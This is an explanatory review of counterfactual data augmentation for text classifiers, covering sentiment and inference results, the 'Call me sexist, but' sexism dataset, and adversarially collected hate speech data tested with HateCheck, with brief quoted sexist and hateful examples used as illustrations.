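# Counterfactual augmentation for hate speech, sexism and fact-verification classifiers

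## What counterfactual augmentation is and what it did for sentiment and inference

Counterfactual augmentation is a way of building training data for text classifiers, which are programs that label texts as, for example, "positive" or "negative", or "sexist" or "not sexist". People take labelled texts and change as few words as they can to make a different label correct. They add the edited texts to the originals, and researchers call the combined set counterfactually augmented data, or CAD. The aim is a classifier that relies on the words that determine the label, not on features that happen to accompany them in one dataset.

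*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) proposed the method for sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Other researchers soon applied it to sexism, hate speech and fact checking. Relying on a wrong cue does more damage in these tasks, because the classifier may remove harmless posts or let a false claim through. Judging the method's results on these later tasks requires knowing its results on the first two, which differed.

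### How an edit breaks a spurious link

A classifier learns correlations between words and labels, but ordinary training doesn't separate the correlations that matter from those that don't. Suppose 100 film reviews in a training set contain the word "horror" and 80 of them are negative. Training gives the word a negative weight because it helps predict the labels in this data, even though it doesn't express an opinion of the film. On a website for horror fans, the same weight produces errors. "Horror" is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in one dataset but has no bearing on the construct, which is what the classifier should measure (here, sentiment). "Dull" and "gripping" are core features because they bear on sentiment wherever they appear.

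Now an editor rewrites each of the 100 reviews so that its label flips. "A dull horror film" becomes "a gripping horror film", and "horror" stays because the label can flip without changing it. Rewriting the 80 negative reviews adds 80 positive ones, and rewriting the 20 positive reviews adds 20 negative ones. "Horror" now appears in 100 reviews with each label, so it no longer helps predict the label. The same is true of every word the editor leaves in place, so nobody has to list the spurious features beforehand. An original and its edited version, which have different labels, form a counterfactual pair.

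Researchers can also use label-flipping edits to test models. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) called a collection of such edits, written by experts from existing test examples, a "contrast set". A model that has learned the construct should label both the original and the edited version correctly. The edits are the same kind as in CAD, but researchers train models on CAD and usually keep contrast sets out of training.

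### Adding edits or replacing originals

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) treat edited texts as ordinary training examples, so any classifier can use them. The classifier gets no information about which original each edited text came from.

How to interpret a gain from counterfactual augmentation depends on the baseline. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on 1,700 original reviews and 1,700 edited ones. If it outperforms a classifier trained on the 1,700 originals alone, the gain may come from having twice as much data. Comparing it with a classifier trained on 3,400 originals keeps the amount of data equal, so a gain shows that edited reviews help more than the same number of additional originals.

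The second comparison, substitution at equal size, is stricter, and it is more useful for most purposes because edits cost money that could be spent on fresh examples. Kaushik and colleagues hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who spent about five minutes on each edited review and four on each edited sentence and were paid 65 cents a revision. Adding edited examples is still a fair test where fresh ones are hard to find, as can happen with rare kinds of abuse, but it cannot show that editing was the best use of the effort.

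### How researchers measure the result

Sentiment and inference datasets usually have about equal numbers of each label, so accuracy, the share of texts a classifier labels correctly, works well enough for them. When one label is rare, a classifier can score high on accuracy without ever detecting it. If 100 of 1,000 posts are sexist, a classifier that flags nothing is 90% accurate but misses every sexist post.

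Researchers therefore often report the F1 score. For a given class, precision P is the share of texts the classifier assigns to that class that belong to it, and recall R is the share of texts in the class that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever P or R is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all the classes, with each class counting equally regardless of its size. The classifier that flags nothing has an F1 of about 0.95 on harmless posts and 0 on sexist ones, so its macro F1 is about 0.47.

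Two further measures separate the kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. The classifier in the example has a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%. Two classifiers with the same macro F1 can differ widely on these rates, which matter more than macro F1 to the people who write the posts.

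The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of measure. An in-domain test uses texts from the same source as the training data, so a spurious feature that helped in training usually helps there too. An out-of-domain test uses texts from another source, where the feature may no longer correlate with the label, so it better tests whether CAD has reduced the model's reliance on spurious features.

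Some studies also test classifiers on edited texts, where high scores can be misleading because a classifier trained on edits may have learned the editors' habits. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on large amounts of text and that researchers adapt to specific tasks, could tell original film reviews from edited ones with 77.3% accuracy. Sen and colleagues kept edited texts out of all their test sets to avoid reporting inflated scores.

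### Film reviews

For sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500 reviews, half of them positive, from a standard collection of IMDb film reviews after excluding the longest fifth. Two workers revised each review, with instructions to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision over four weeks, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review. The training portion contained 1,707 original reviews and 1,707 revised ones.

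Classifiers trained only on original reviews often failed on the edited ones. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, scored 80.0% on original reviews and 51.0% on edited ones, which is about chance. BERT dropped much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. The support vector machine did poorly on the edits because, as its weights showed, it had treated words such as "romantic" as positive and "horror" as negative. After it was trained on originals and edits together, it no longer used those words to predict sentiment.

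Kaushik and colleagues also made the equal-size comparison, with 3,400 training reviews on each side. The figures for BERT are these:

| Test data | Half originals, half edits | Originals only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IMDb reviews (in-domain) | 88.5 | 90.2 | −1.7 |
| Edited IMDb reviews | 95.1 | 86.1 | +9.0 |
| Amazon product reviews (out-of-domain) | 85.1 | 80.0 | +5.1 |
| Tweets (out-of-domain) | 82.9 | 79.3 | +3.6 |
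| Yelp business reviews (out-of-domain) | 89.4 | 85.3 | +4.1 |

Augmentation lowered BERT's accuracy by under two points on in-domain reviews and raised it by about four points on out-of-domain text. The nine-point figure for edited reviews is the least informative, for the reason given above. Kaushik and colleagues ran the same out-of-domain tests with four other classifiers, and augmentation improved accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons across all five. Some of the weaker classifiers gained far more than BERT. Naive Bayes, an old method that multiplies word probabilities, rose from 66.9% to 82.6% on Amazon reviews. Sen and colleagues also found an out-of-domain gain for BERT on another set of tweets, though it was smaller.

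### Inference

Each natural language inference example pairs a premise with a hypothesis and is labeled by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). The usual training dataset is SNLI, whose premises are image captions. Crowdworkers who had to write a contradiction often just negated the caption, so words such as "nobody" came to signal contradiction whatever the premise was. Kaushik and colleagues found that a classifier given only the hypothesis could still label 69% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Similarly, some fact-checking classifiers predict a verdict from the claim without using the evidence.

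Their workers edited about 1,670 training pairs in four ways each, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to produce each of the two other labels. With the originals, this made 8,300 pairs. The edits weakened the shortcut. On ordinary SNLI pairs, a classifier that saw only hypotheses scored 44.0% after training on the augmented set, against 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. BERT, which read both sentences, scored 4.3 points lower on ordinary pairs after augmented training (73.5% against 77.8%) and 11.7 points higher on edited ones (67.1% against 55.4%). But Kaushik and colleagues ran no out-of-domain test for inference, and the gain on edited pairs doesn't show how well BERT would do on one.

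In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more pretraining, on the 8,300 augmented pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the roughly 1,700 originals alone. They tested the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with premises from ten sources. The augmented set did no better than the ordinary samples of the same size. It did beat the originals alone, so the edits helped when added to existing data. Whether the method appears to work therefore depends on which comparison is used.

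Huang and colleagues linked the small benefit to a lack of variety. A minimal edit repeats most of its original, and the augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size. They also found that the augmented classifier did worse than the one trained on 1,700 originals when tested on MNLI pairs with "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis, a phrase that introduces a negation without changing the right answer. The likely cause is that the editors had used negation to create contradictions, which strengthened the link between the two that the method was meant to break.

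### Why incomplete edits do harm

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced these failures to the same mechanism that makes the method work. Any word an editor leaves in place loses its correlation with the label, whether the word is spurious or core.

In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady and her two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to make the hypothesis contradict the premise. Changing "two" to "three" would also have worked, but one edit is enough, so "two" now appears under both labels. A classifier trained on many such pairs learns to check verbs and neglect numbers. It will then miss contradictions that depend on a number, which a classifier trained on ordinary data might have caught.

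Joshi and He use a simple mathematical model to make the argument. Each text has a label y, either +1 or −1, a set of core features c that scatter around y·m, and a set of spurious features s that scatter around y·k, where m and k are fixed. In the original data, both c and s correlate with the label, so a linear classifier fitted by least squares gives weight to both. A complete edit shifts c by −2y·m, which moves its average to that of the opposite class, and leaves s unchanged. When the original and edited texts are combined, s no longer correlates with the label, and the fitted classifier gives it the correct weight of zero.

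If the editors change only some of the core features (c₁) and leave the rest (c₂) alone, the label flips while c₂ stays the same. In the combined data, c₂ therefore has no correlation with the label either, and its weight also falls to zero. Joshi and He prove that if c₁ carries too small a part of the core signal, the augmented classifier makes larger errors on new data than one trained without the edits, because ignoring most of the core features can increase error more than relying on a spurious feature does.

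The same thing happened with real edits. Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as inserting words, swapping a word or adding a negation, and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of a single type. They compared this with training on a similar number of ordinary pairs. Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on word swaps from 75.2% to 67.8% and on negations from 69.3% to 55.0%. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases carried over better to other types, probably because that category is broad enough to include several of them. Mixing more types of edit into a training set of fixed size raised accuracy on MNLI.

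With all edit types combined and training sets of equal size, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edits and 59.7% without, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. The edits helped only in training sets below about 2,000 examples. Above that size, more ordinary data kept adding new core features, while more edits mostly repeated the types already there. The difference between the two models is consistent with this explanation, because RoBERTa can already learn much of what the edits show from ordinary pairs and so gains less from them.

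These experiments don't establish why sentiment avoided this problem, but length is a plausible reason. A film review states its opinion many times, so an editor has to change most of those statements to reverse it. In an inference pair, changing one word is often enough to change the label, so the edits can leave much more of the relevant wording untouched. If length is the reason, short texts such as tweets and factual claims should behave more like inference pairs than film reviews, unless the construct being classified depends on only a few kinds of words.

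### The earlier pattern and the results of 2025 and 2026

In earlier work on sentiment, counterfactual edits slightly lowered in-domain performance but improved out-of-domain performance with training sets of equal size. BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points out-of-domain in the original experiments. For inference, the edits brought no out-of-domain gain at equal size. They lowered RoBERTa's score by nearly four points in one comparison and made errors with negation more frequent. They helped mainly when added to a small training set.

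Newer work mostly reinforces this. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) added the human edits of Kaushik and colleagues to the original training texts and tested the resulting classifiers on other sources. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 89.5% on Amazon reviews and from 67.4% to 85.6% on SST-2, another film-review dataset. These gains are much larger than those of 2019, but the comparison did not control for training set size, so part of each gain may be due to the extra data alone.

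Their inference results are even harder to interpret. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 34.9% to 37.5% when the edits changed the premise and to 52.1% when they changed the hypothesis. Guessing among the three labels gives about 33%, so the classifier trained without edits had hardly learned the task, and the rise to 52.1% may be due only to having more training examples. On ANLI, a harder collection designed to trip up models, accuracy fell from 35.0% to 33.9% with premise edits and to 30.1% with hypothesis edits.

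Wang and colleagues also had large language models write the edits, revising each text until a classifier's prediction changed. For sentiment, the machine edits did almost as well as the human ones, with 88.0% to 89.3% on Amazon reviews. For inference, they left MNLI accuracy between 31.0% and 37.4%, around the level of guessing. An edit can change a classifier's prediction without changing the text's true label, and inference offers more opportunities for this mistake. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had mixed results when they added machine-written edits to inference and topic data in six languages, and they attributed the limited gains to flaws in the edits.

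Román Jaimes (2025) reports the most favourable recent figure for inference in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. Román Jaimes had a language model rewrite SNLI premises while the hypothesis stayed fixed, kept only the edits that several model judges all accepted, and mixed them with a fresh sample of ordinary pairs in each round of training. A small classifier then labelled both members correctly in 81.0% of counterfactual pairs, up from 63.5%, while its in-domain accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The mixing addresses the earlier concern about in-domain losses. But the test pairs were produced by the same process as the training edits, so the result does not settle the question Huang and colleagues raised about data from other sources.

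## Sexist tweets edited by crowdworkers

Counterfactual edits worked better for film reviews than for inference, and sexist tweets can help test whether text length explains the difference. Tweets are short, but sexist statements usually mention women or men, so sexism depends heavily on gendered words. Edits that cover those words may therefore help even in short texts.

Samory, Sen and colleagues applied the method to sexism detection in *Call me sexist, but* (2021), first released as *Unsex me here* (2020). They asked whether classifiers detect sexism as psychologists define it, and whether small changes in wording cause them to make errors. To answer the second question, they used edited tweets as both test texts and training data.

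### A codebook from psychological scales

Psychologists measure sexism with scales, which are questionnaires that ask people how much they agree with a series of statements. Samory and colleagues collected 941 statements from 29 scales published between 1936 and 2015. They dropped 105 for problems such as depending on one country, one culture or the reader's own gender, then removed 72 near-duplicates. Of the remaining 764, 536 express a sexist view and 228 express the opposite view. Five crowdworkers then labelled each statement, and the majority label matched the scale's for 743 of them. Most of the 21 exceptions expressed sexism against men or benevolent sexism, meaning praise or protectiveness that treats women as less capable.

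Seven of the scales supplied the codebook, which sets out four kinds of sexist content:

| Kind of content | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural expectations | Rules for how women or men ought to behave | "Girls shouldn't be allowed to be commentators for football games" |
| Stereotypes and comparisons | Claims about how women and men differ | "Men are better leaders than women" |
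| Endorsements of inequality | Arguments that unequal treatment is right | Employers should prefer men for many jobs |
| Denial of inequality and rejection of feminism | Claims that inequality is over, or opposition to feminism | Women who ask for equality really want special favours |

Scale statements are always polite but tweets often aren't, so annotators using the codebook judge phrasing separately from content. A text counts as sexist if either is sexist. A tweet can be sexist in its phrasing if it insults someone because of their sex, even when it states no opinion about women or men in general. An insult that has nothing to do with the person's sex is uncivil but not sexist.

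### Five sources and their new labels

Samory and colleagues applied the codebook to the scale statements and to four sets of tweets. Two sets came from Waseem and Hovy's *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), which labelled more than 16,000 tweets for racism and sexism. Samory and colleagues call the sexist tweets "hostile" and those with neither label "other". The third set, of benevolent sexism, came from Jha and Mamidi, who had searched Twitter in 2017 for phrases typical of it. The fourth set was new and consisted of tweets from 2008 to 2019 containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". Samory and colleagues removed the phrase before annotation because a pilot study showed that it led annotators to expect sexism.

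| Source | Texts | Annotated | Sexist under the codebook | Edits produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tweets | 2,866 | 678 | 278 (41%) | 567 |
| Benevolent tweets | 678 | 678 | 183 (27%) | 396 |
| Other tweets | 7,960 | 678 | 8 (1%) | 21 |
| "Call me sexist" tweets | 3,826 | 1,280 | 773 (60%) | 1,134 |
| Scale statements | 764 | 764 | 536 (70%) | 129 |

Earlier researchers had labelled every hostile and benevolent tweet sexist. Under the codebook, only 461 of the 1,356 in the sample, about a third, kept that label. One reason is that the earlier researchers often treated rudeness as sexism. About half of the uncivil hostile tweets turned out not to be sexist. Some of these were attacks on a particular woman that didn't refer to her sex, and another was a complaint about "useless" people in general.

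Five crowdworkers who had passed a test on the codebook judged each text, and a text needed three votes to count as sexist. By contrast, Waseem and Hovy had labelled the tweets in their dataset themselves, with one outside annotator.

The new labels have weaknesses too. Workers saw each tweet without the conversation around it, so they could miss sarcasm or mistake a quotation for the writer's own view. They agreed less about content than about phrasing (0.62 against 0.82 on Randolph's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of their few mistakes on the scale statements involved benevolent sexism or sexism against men, so they may also have missed some tweets containing benevolent sexism.

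Samory and colleagues searched for the new tweets after they had been posted, so they could not collect any that Twitter or the writer had already deleted. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets*, Fröhling's guide to documenting data, uses this collection as its worked example and points out that Twitter's rules listed "sexist tropes" as grounds for removal. Blatantly sexist tweets are probably missing most often.

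### Removing the sexism

Workers changed each sexist text as little as they could to make it non-sexist while keeping it coherent. They earned 20 cents per edit. For example, a worker could change "women are usually not as smart as men" to "women are rarely not as smart as men", which reverses the claim, or to "women are usually not as tall as men", which replaces a stereotype with a fact about averages. Workers wrote 2,247 edits of 1,303 sexist texts, editing many texts more than once. Workers then judged the edits the same way they had judged the originals, and Samory and colleagues discarded any edits still judged sexist.

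Crowdworkers edited sexist tweets to make them non-sexist, but not the reverse. GESIS, the German social science institute that hosts the data, gives ethical reasons for this, since the reverse task would have meant paying people to write new sexist statements. As a result, only the non-sexist class gained edited texts, whereas with film reviews both classes did.

Both repairs of the "smart" example keep "women" and "men", but Sen and colleagues, who reused the data, found that 79% of the edits added or removed a gender word. One worker turned "Females should not commentate on sport" into "AI should not commentate on sport". Another replaced the women in a tweet about driving trucks with "people without proper license". These edits are construct-driven, meaning they change the words that express the construct. Replacing the group is often the quickest way to remove the sexism, and it leaves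 the rest of the sentence intact.

An editor can also keep the group and change what the sentence says about it. The instructions for language models in *People Make Better Edits* (2023) include a tweet whose writer finds it weird when girls have ugly handwriting or boys have good handwriting. They advise against replacing "girls" and "boys" with "people" and dropping part of the sentence. Instead, they recommend keeping both words and saying that it is nice when either has beautiful writing. Edits like this provide the non-sexist examples with gender words that a classifier needs.

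### Results on ordinary and edited tweets

Samory and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, which gives each word a weight; a convolutional neural network (CNN), which picks up short sequences of words; and BERT. They used three training sets: the older tweets (hostile, benevolent and other), the "call me sexist" tweets, and an omnibus set combining all five sources. Each set had an original and an augmented version of the same size, both half sexist and half non-sexist.

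In the augmented version, edits replaced half of the non-sexist texts, so the two versions being compared were the same size. A set of 1,000 texts, for example, would contain 500 sexist originals, 250 non-sexist originals and 250 edits. Keeping some ordinary non-sexist texts made it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising the workers' style.

The tests also came in an ordinary version and an edited one, which kept the same sexist texts but replaced all the non-sexist texts with edits. Logistic regression trained on the older tweets without edits scored about 90% F1 on the ordinary version and below 70% on the edited one. Since the sexist texts were the same, the score fell because the classifier wrongly flagged more non-sexist texts. If it caught 90% of the sexist tweets, a macro F1 of 70% means it flagged nearly half of the edited, harmless ones.

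The CNN and BERT also did much worse on edited texts. Training with edits largely removed the problem for all three, and their scores on edited texts held steady or improved. This shows that the classifiers had learned to handle this kind of edit, but it is weaker evidence about sexism in general, because the same pool of workers wrote both the training and test edits under the same instructions.

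The results on ordinary tweets are better evidence. Classifiers trained with edits also did slightly better on these, though the difference was within the margin of error, and they caught between 1% and 10% more of the sexist originals, depending on the dataset. On film reviews, training with edits had improved BERT's out-of-domain performance but slightly reduced its in-domain performance. Samory and colleagues found no such loss here, although Sen and colleagues later measured one on the same data. Samory and colleagues also examined BERT's errors after training on the omnibus set. Adding edits to the training data made it better at telling sexist insults from other insults, but with or without them it made more mistakes on benevolent sexism and on texts that the workers had disagreed about.

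### Two shortcuts in the older tweets

A classifier can score 90% on ordinary tweets and still fail on edited ones because the labels of the older tweets are easy to guess. Samory and colleagues built a baseline that called a text sexist if it contained any word that is gendered by definition, such as "mother" or "waitress". This rule reached 73% macro F1 on the older tweets with their earlier labels, without any training. Sexist tweets in that collection usually mention gender and the others often don't, so a classifier can score well by detecting the topic.

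Perspective, a Google tool that many sites use for moderation, rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. It did worse on the tweets than the rule and all the other methods. It rated the sexist benevolent tweets as less toxic than the non-sexist hostile ones, which is reasonable for a measure of toxicity but unhelpful for finding sexism in polite language.

The other shortcut was "Kat", the name of a woman who appeared on the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) explains that the show's hashtag brought many sexist tweets about its female participants into Waseem and Hovy's collection. Under the codebook, however, many of the attacks on Kat were rude but not sexist. Her name therefore became one of the strongest signs of a non-sexist tweet, and a classifier could use it to label those tweets correctly without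 learning to distinguish sexist insults from other insults.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) had found similar problems in these tweets in *Detection of Abusive Language*. The words "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among those most closely tied to abuse in the collection, because so many of its tweets concern women in sports broadcasting. A classifier trained on the collection flagged 70% of 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, although at most about 5% of the 500 were abusive. They also found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, so a classifier could do well by learning how two people write.

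### How the word weights changed

Samory and colleagues report that "Kat" lost its prominence after augmentation, while more general words such as "people" and "kid" came to indicate a non-sexist text. Sen and colleagues published the weights from their own logistic regression, trained on the same tweets with the same proportion of edits. A positive weight pushes a text towards "sexist" and a negative one towards "non-sexist":

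| Word | Without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|
| women | 3.67 | 6.08 |
| woman | 2.39 | 4.31 |
| girl | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| men | 3.86 | 4.60 |
| football | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| people | −1.97 | −3.37 |
| adults | not in top 20 | −1.74 |
| grownups | not in top 20 | −1.54 |
| Kat | −1.50 | not in top 20 |

The weight of the word "football" fell by more than half, as the theory predicts. Workers who rewrote tweets about women commentators usually kept the mention of football, so the word also appeared in non-sexist texts. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the edits weakened a spurious feature.

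"Kat" is a weaker case. The name indicated the non-sexist class, and nobody edited non-sexist tweets into sexist ones, so the method could not directly balance it. The more likely reason for its decline is that edited tweets replaced half the non-sexist originals, including many about Kat. Non-sexist tweets from any other source might have had the same effect.

The augmented classifier, however, relied more on whether a text mentions gender, which is the cue behind the 73% baseline. Workers mostly removed gender words, and every edited tweet went into the non-sexist class, so that class now held many texts that resembled sexist tweets but didn't mention women or men. Samory and colleagues took the new words as a sign that the classifier had learned something more general. That is fair for "football" and "Kat", but "adults" and "grownups" became signs of a harmless text because workers had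 used them to replace gender words.

Joshi and He's argument about incomplete edits applies here. When a worker replaces "females" with "AI" but keeps "should not commentate on sport", the classifier learns that "should not" makes no difference, even though telling a group what it should not do is the first kind of sexist content in the codebook. Neither mentioning the group nor stating a prohibition is sexist alone, and logistic regression cannot represent their combination because it adds up separate word weights. BERT can, but it still needs non-sexist examples that mention women to learn to recognize when the combination is absent.

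Samory and colleagues did not compare edits with newly collected tweets on the same topics, so their study leaves open whether editing was the best way to correct the older data. Wiegand and colleagues suggested a simpler remedy: collect random tweets containing words such as "football" and add them to the training set, since few of them will be sexist. Labelling a new tweet cost 30 cents, at six cents for each of five judgements. An edit cost 20 cents to write, plus another 30 if five workers also checked it. A comparison between edits and new tweets could also have included harmless tweets about women, which most of the edits did not provide.

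### The scale statements

The scale statements come closest to testing whether the classifiers learned to recognize sexism itself, because they were written to measure it and their polite wording gives classifiers no insults to rely on. All the classifiers did poorly on them. BERT trained on the omnibus set did best, scoring 0.63 F1 with edits and 0.60 without. Even classifiers trained on scale statements alone reached only 0.72 on held-out ones.

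The three-point gain is small, and so is the test. The scales contain 228 non-sexist statements, so a test with equal classes can have at most 456 statements, and three points correspond to roughly 14 of them. Samory and colleagues describe the omnibus set as including scale statements, although they call the result out-of-domain. Comparing 0.63 with 0.60 is still fair because both versions drew on the same sources, but it doesn't show how the edits would affect a classifier trained without scale statements.

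The change in the word weights may explain why the gain was so small. Sexist and non-sexist scale statements are both about women and men, so giving more weight to gender words does little to separate them. It can help more on social media, where many harmless posts don't mention gender, and Sen and colleagues found a larger gain when they tested on sexist posts from another source. But relying on gender words also led augmented classifiers to flag harmless posts about women more often, as Sen, Samory and colleagues found in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022).

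## Hate speech written to fool a classifier, then minimally edited

The edits to the sexist tweets all went from sexist to harmless. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built a hate speech dataset whose edits go in both directions and often keep the group's name. Their annotators also wrote new texts to fool the current classifier, and the researchers retrained it on these and repeated the process. The last classifier did far better than the first, but the researchers added the new texts and the edits to the training data together, so it is hard to tell what the edits contributed.

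### Four rounds of writing and retraining

Researchers call this procedure dynamic adversarial data collection. An annotator types a text into a web page and states whether it is hateful. The current classifier immediately labels the text too, and the annotator sees whether the two labels differ. After each round, the researchers train a new classifier on the enlarged dataset, and the annotators try to fool it in the next round.

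Vidgen and colleagues counted a text as hateful if it abused people for a group characteristic such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. They used RoBERTa in every round and trained the first version, M1, on 11 existing English datasets with 468,928 texts, 22% of them hateful or toxic. They then added the data from round 1 to train M2, from rounds 1 and 2 to train M3, and from rounds 1 to 3 to train M4.

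| Round | Classifier to fool | What the annotators worked from | Texts | Edits | Hateful | Agreement on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 | Their own ideas | 11,157 | none | 65% | not reported |
| 2 | M2 | A list of known weaknesses | 9,996 | half | 50% | 0.815 |
| 3 | M3 | Real hateful posts, substantially reworked | 9,950 | half | 50% | 0.55 |
| 4 | M4 | Real posts about one assigned group | 10,152 | half | 50% | 0.52 |

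The four rounds produced 41,255 texts, about 15,000 of them edits. The round 2 list had 22 prompts. Some were for hateful texts of a certain form, such as rhetorical questions or contempt expressed in positive words. Others were for harmless texts that resemble hate, such as complaints about objects, insults to one person that don't refer to a group, and counter speech (replies that oppose hate).

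Unlike the sexism study, this one needed people to write hateful texts. Vidgen and colleagues hired 20 annotators at £16 an hour, trained them and met them daily. Because the team was small, the annotators' habits showed up in the data. After round 2, the researchers found that a classifier scored well when the same annotators had written the training and test texts, but much worse on texts by annotators who had written none of the training texts. From then on, they took about half of each test set from such annotators. They also banned templates, in which an annotator repeats one sentence and changes only the group.

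### How the annotators edited, and who checked

Annotators followed four rules when they edited a text:

1. The edited text must be realistic.
2. It must clearly meet the definition of its new label.
3. Edits should vary as much as possible, both in the groups and kinds of hate they cover and in how they change the text.
4. The annotator should change as little as possible while keeping to the other rules.

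The third rule guards against the narrow range of edits that Joshi and He warned about. Annotators got no feedback from the classifier while editing, so their edits are ordinary counterfactuals, not attempts to fool it.

Some edits changed the target of an attack, for example from a racial group to the local council. Like most of the sexism edits, these removed the identity term and kept the hostile wording. Other common edits kept the group's name but made the text harmless, which was rare in the sexism data. They reversed the sentiment ("It's wonderful having gay people round here"), negated the attack ("Muslims are not a threat to the UK"), or quoted the attack in order to object to it. When an edit quotes an attack, the hostile words stay too, and only the surrounding sentence shows that the text is harmless.

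From round 2 on, three to five other annotators checked each original that had fooled the classifier, but only one checked each edit. These checkers could accept a text, reject its label, or flag it as unrealistic. Experts then reviewed the disputed texts, between 760 and 981 in each round. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It covers only the originals, because each edit had a single checker. Agreement fell after round 2, partly because the annotators wrote more implicit hate, on which people disagree more often. The checks also missed 18 edits that had not changed the label.

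### HateCheck

Vidgen and colleagues tested the classifiers on texts from outside the project, taken from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). *HateCheck* contains 29 functional tests designed to diagnose specific weaknesses. Each test is a set of short texts that require the same ability and share one correct label.

Röttger and colleagues listed 59 candidate abilities to test in HateCheck, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They kept those for which they could write texts with an undisputed label, which excluded humour. Eighteen of the resulting tests cover forms of hate, such as threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question, and hate with altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hate, such as denials of hate, counter speech and slurs that a group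 has reclaimed. Each harmless text is a minimal edit of a hateful one (for example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants"), so this part of HateCheck is a contrast set.

The collection has 3,728 cases, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless, that average about nine words. Most come from templates that the researchers filled with the names of seven groups, so that each group appears equally often. Five annotators labelled every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and all others from the same template.

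About 69% of the cases are hateful, so a classifier that flags everything would be 69% accurate. Two BERT models, each trained on a different widely used dataset, did worse, at 63% and 60%. Perspective reached 77% overall but only 48% on the harmless cases. None of the three classifiers got more than 13% right on denials of hate, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die.

Researchers have since extended the tests to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia. The harmless cases are still harder for many models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports results for three open language models given a definition of hate speech but no training examples. On counter speech that quotes hate, Llama-3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%.

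### Fewer errors, and a change in their kind

Annotators fooled M1 with 54.7% of their texts, M2 with 34.3%, M3 with 27.8% and M4 with 27.7%. The paper also gives separate rates for hateful and harmless texts, but the two classes are swapped between its prose and its table. For round 1, the prose gives an error rate of 64.6% on hateful texts and 49.2% on harmless ones, and the table gives the reverse.

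The class sizes show that the table is right. Round 1 has 7,197 hateful texts and 3,960 harmless ones. Error rates of 49.2% on the hateful texts and 64.6% on the harmless ones give about 6,100 errors in 11,157 texts, which matches the reported 54.7%. Swapping the two rates would give 59.1%. In round 4 the classes are equal in size, so swapping the rates would not change the overall error rate. But the paper also reports error rates for five types of hate. Weighted by the number of texts of each type, they average 31.8%, close to the table's 31.7% for hateful texts.

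M1 and M2 had higher error rates on harmless texts than on hateful ones, and the reverse was true of M3 and M4. Between M2 and M3, the error rate on harmless texts fell from 38.9% to 20.5%, while the rate on hateful texts rose from 29.7% to 35.1%. M3 was the first classifier trained on edits, so the edits may have reduced false alarms but also made the classifier miss more hate. However, the annotators also began to work from real posts at that point, and more of what they wrote was implicit hate, which is harder to detect.

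The researchers also tested every classifier on held-out texts from each round. These are the macro F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: older datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| M2: the same and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| M3: the same and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
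| M4: the same and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

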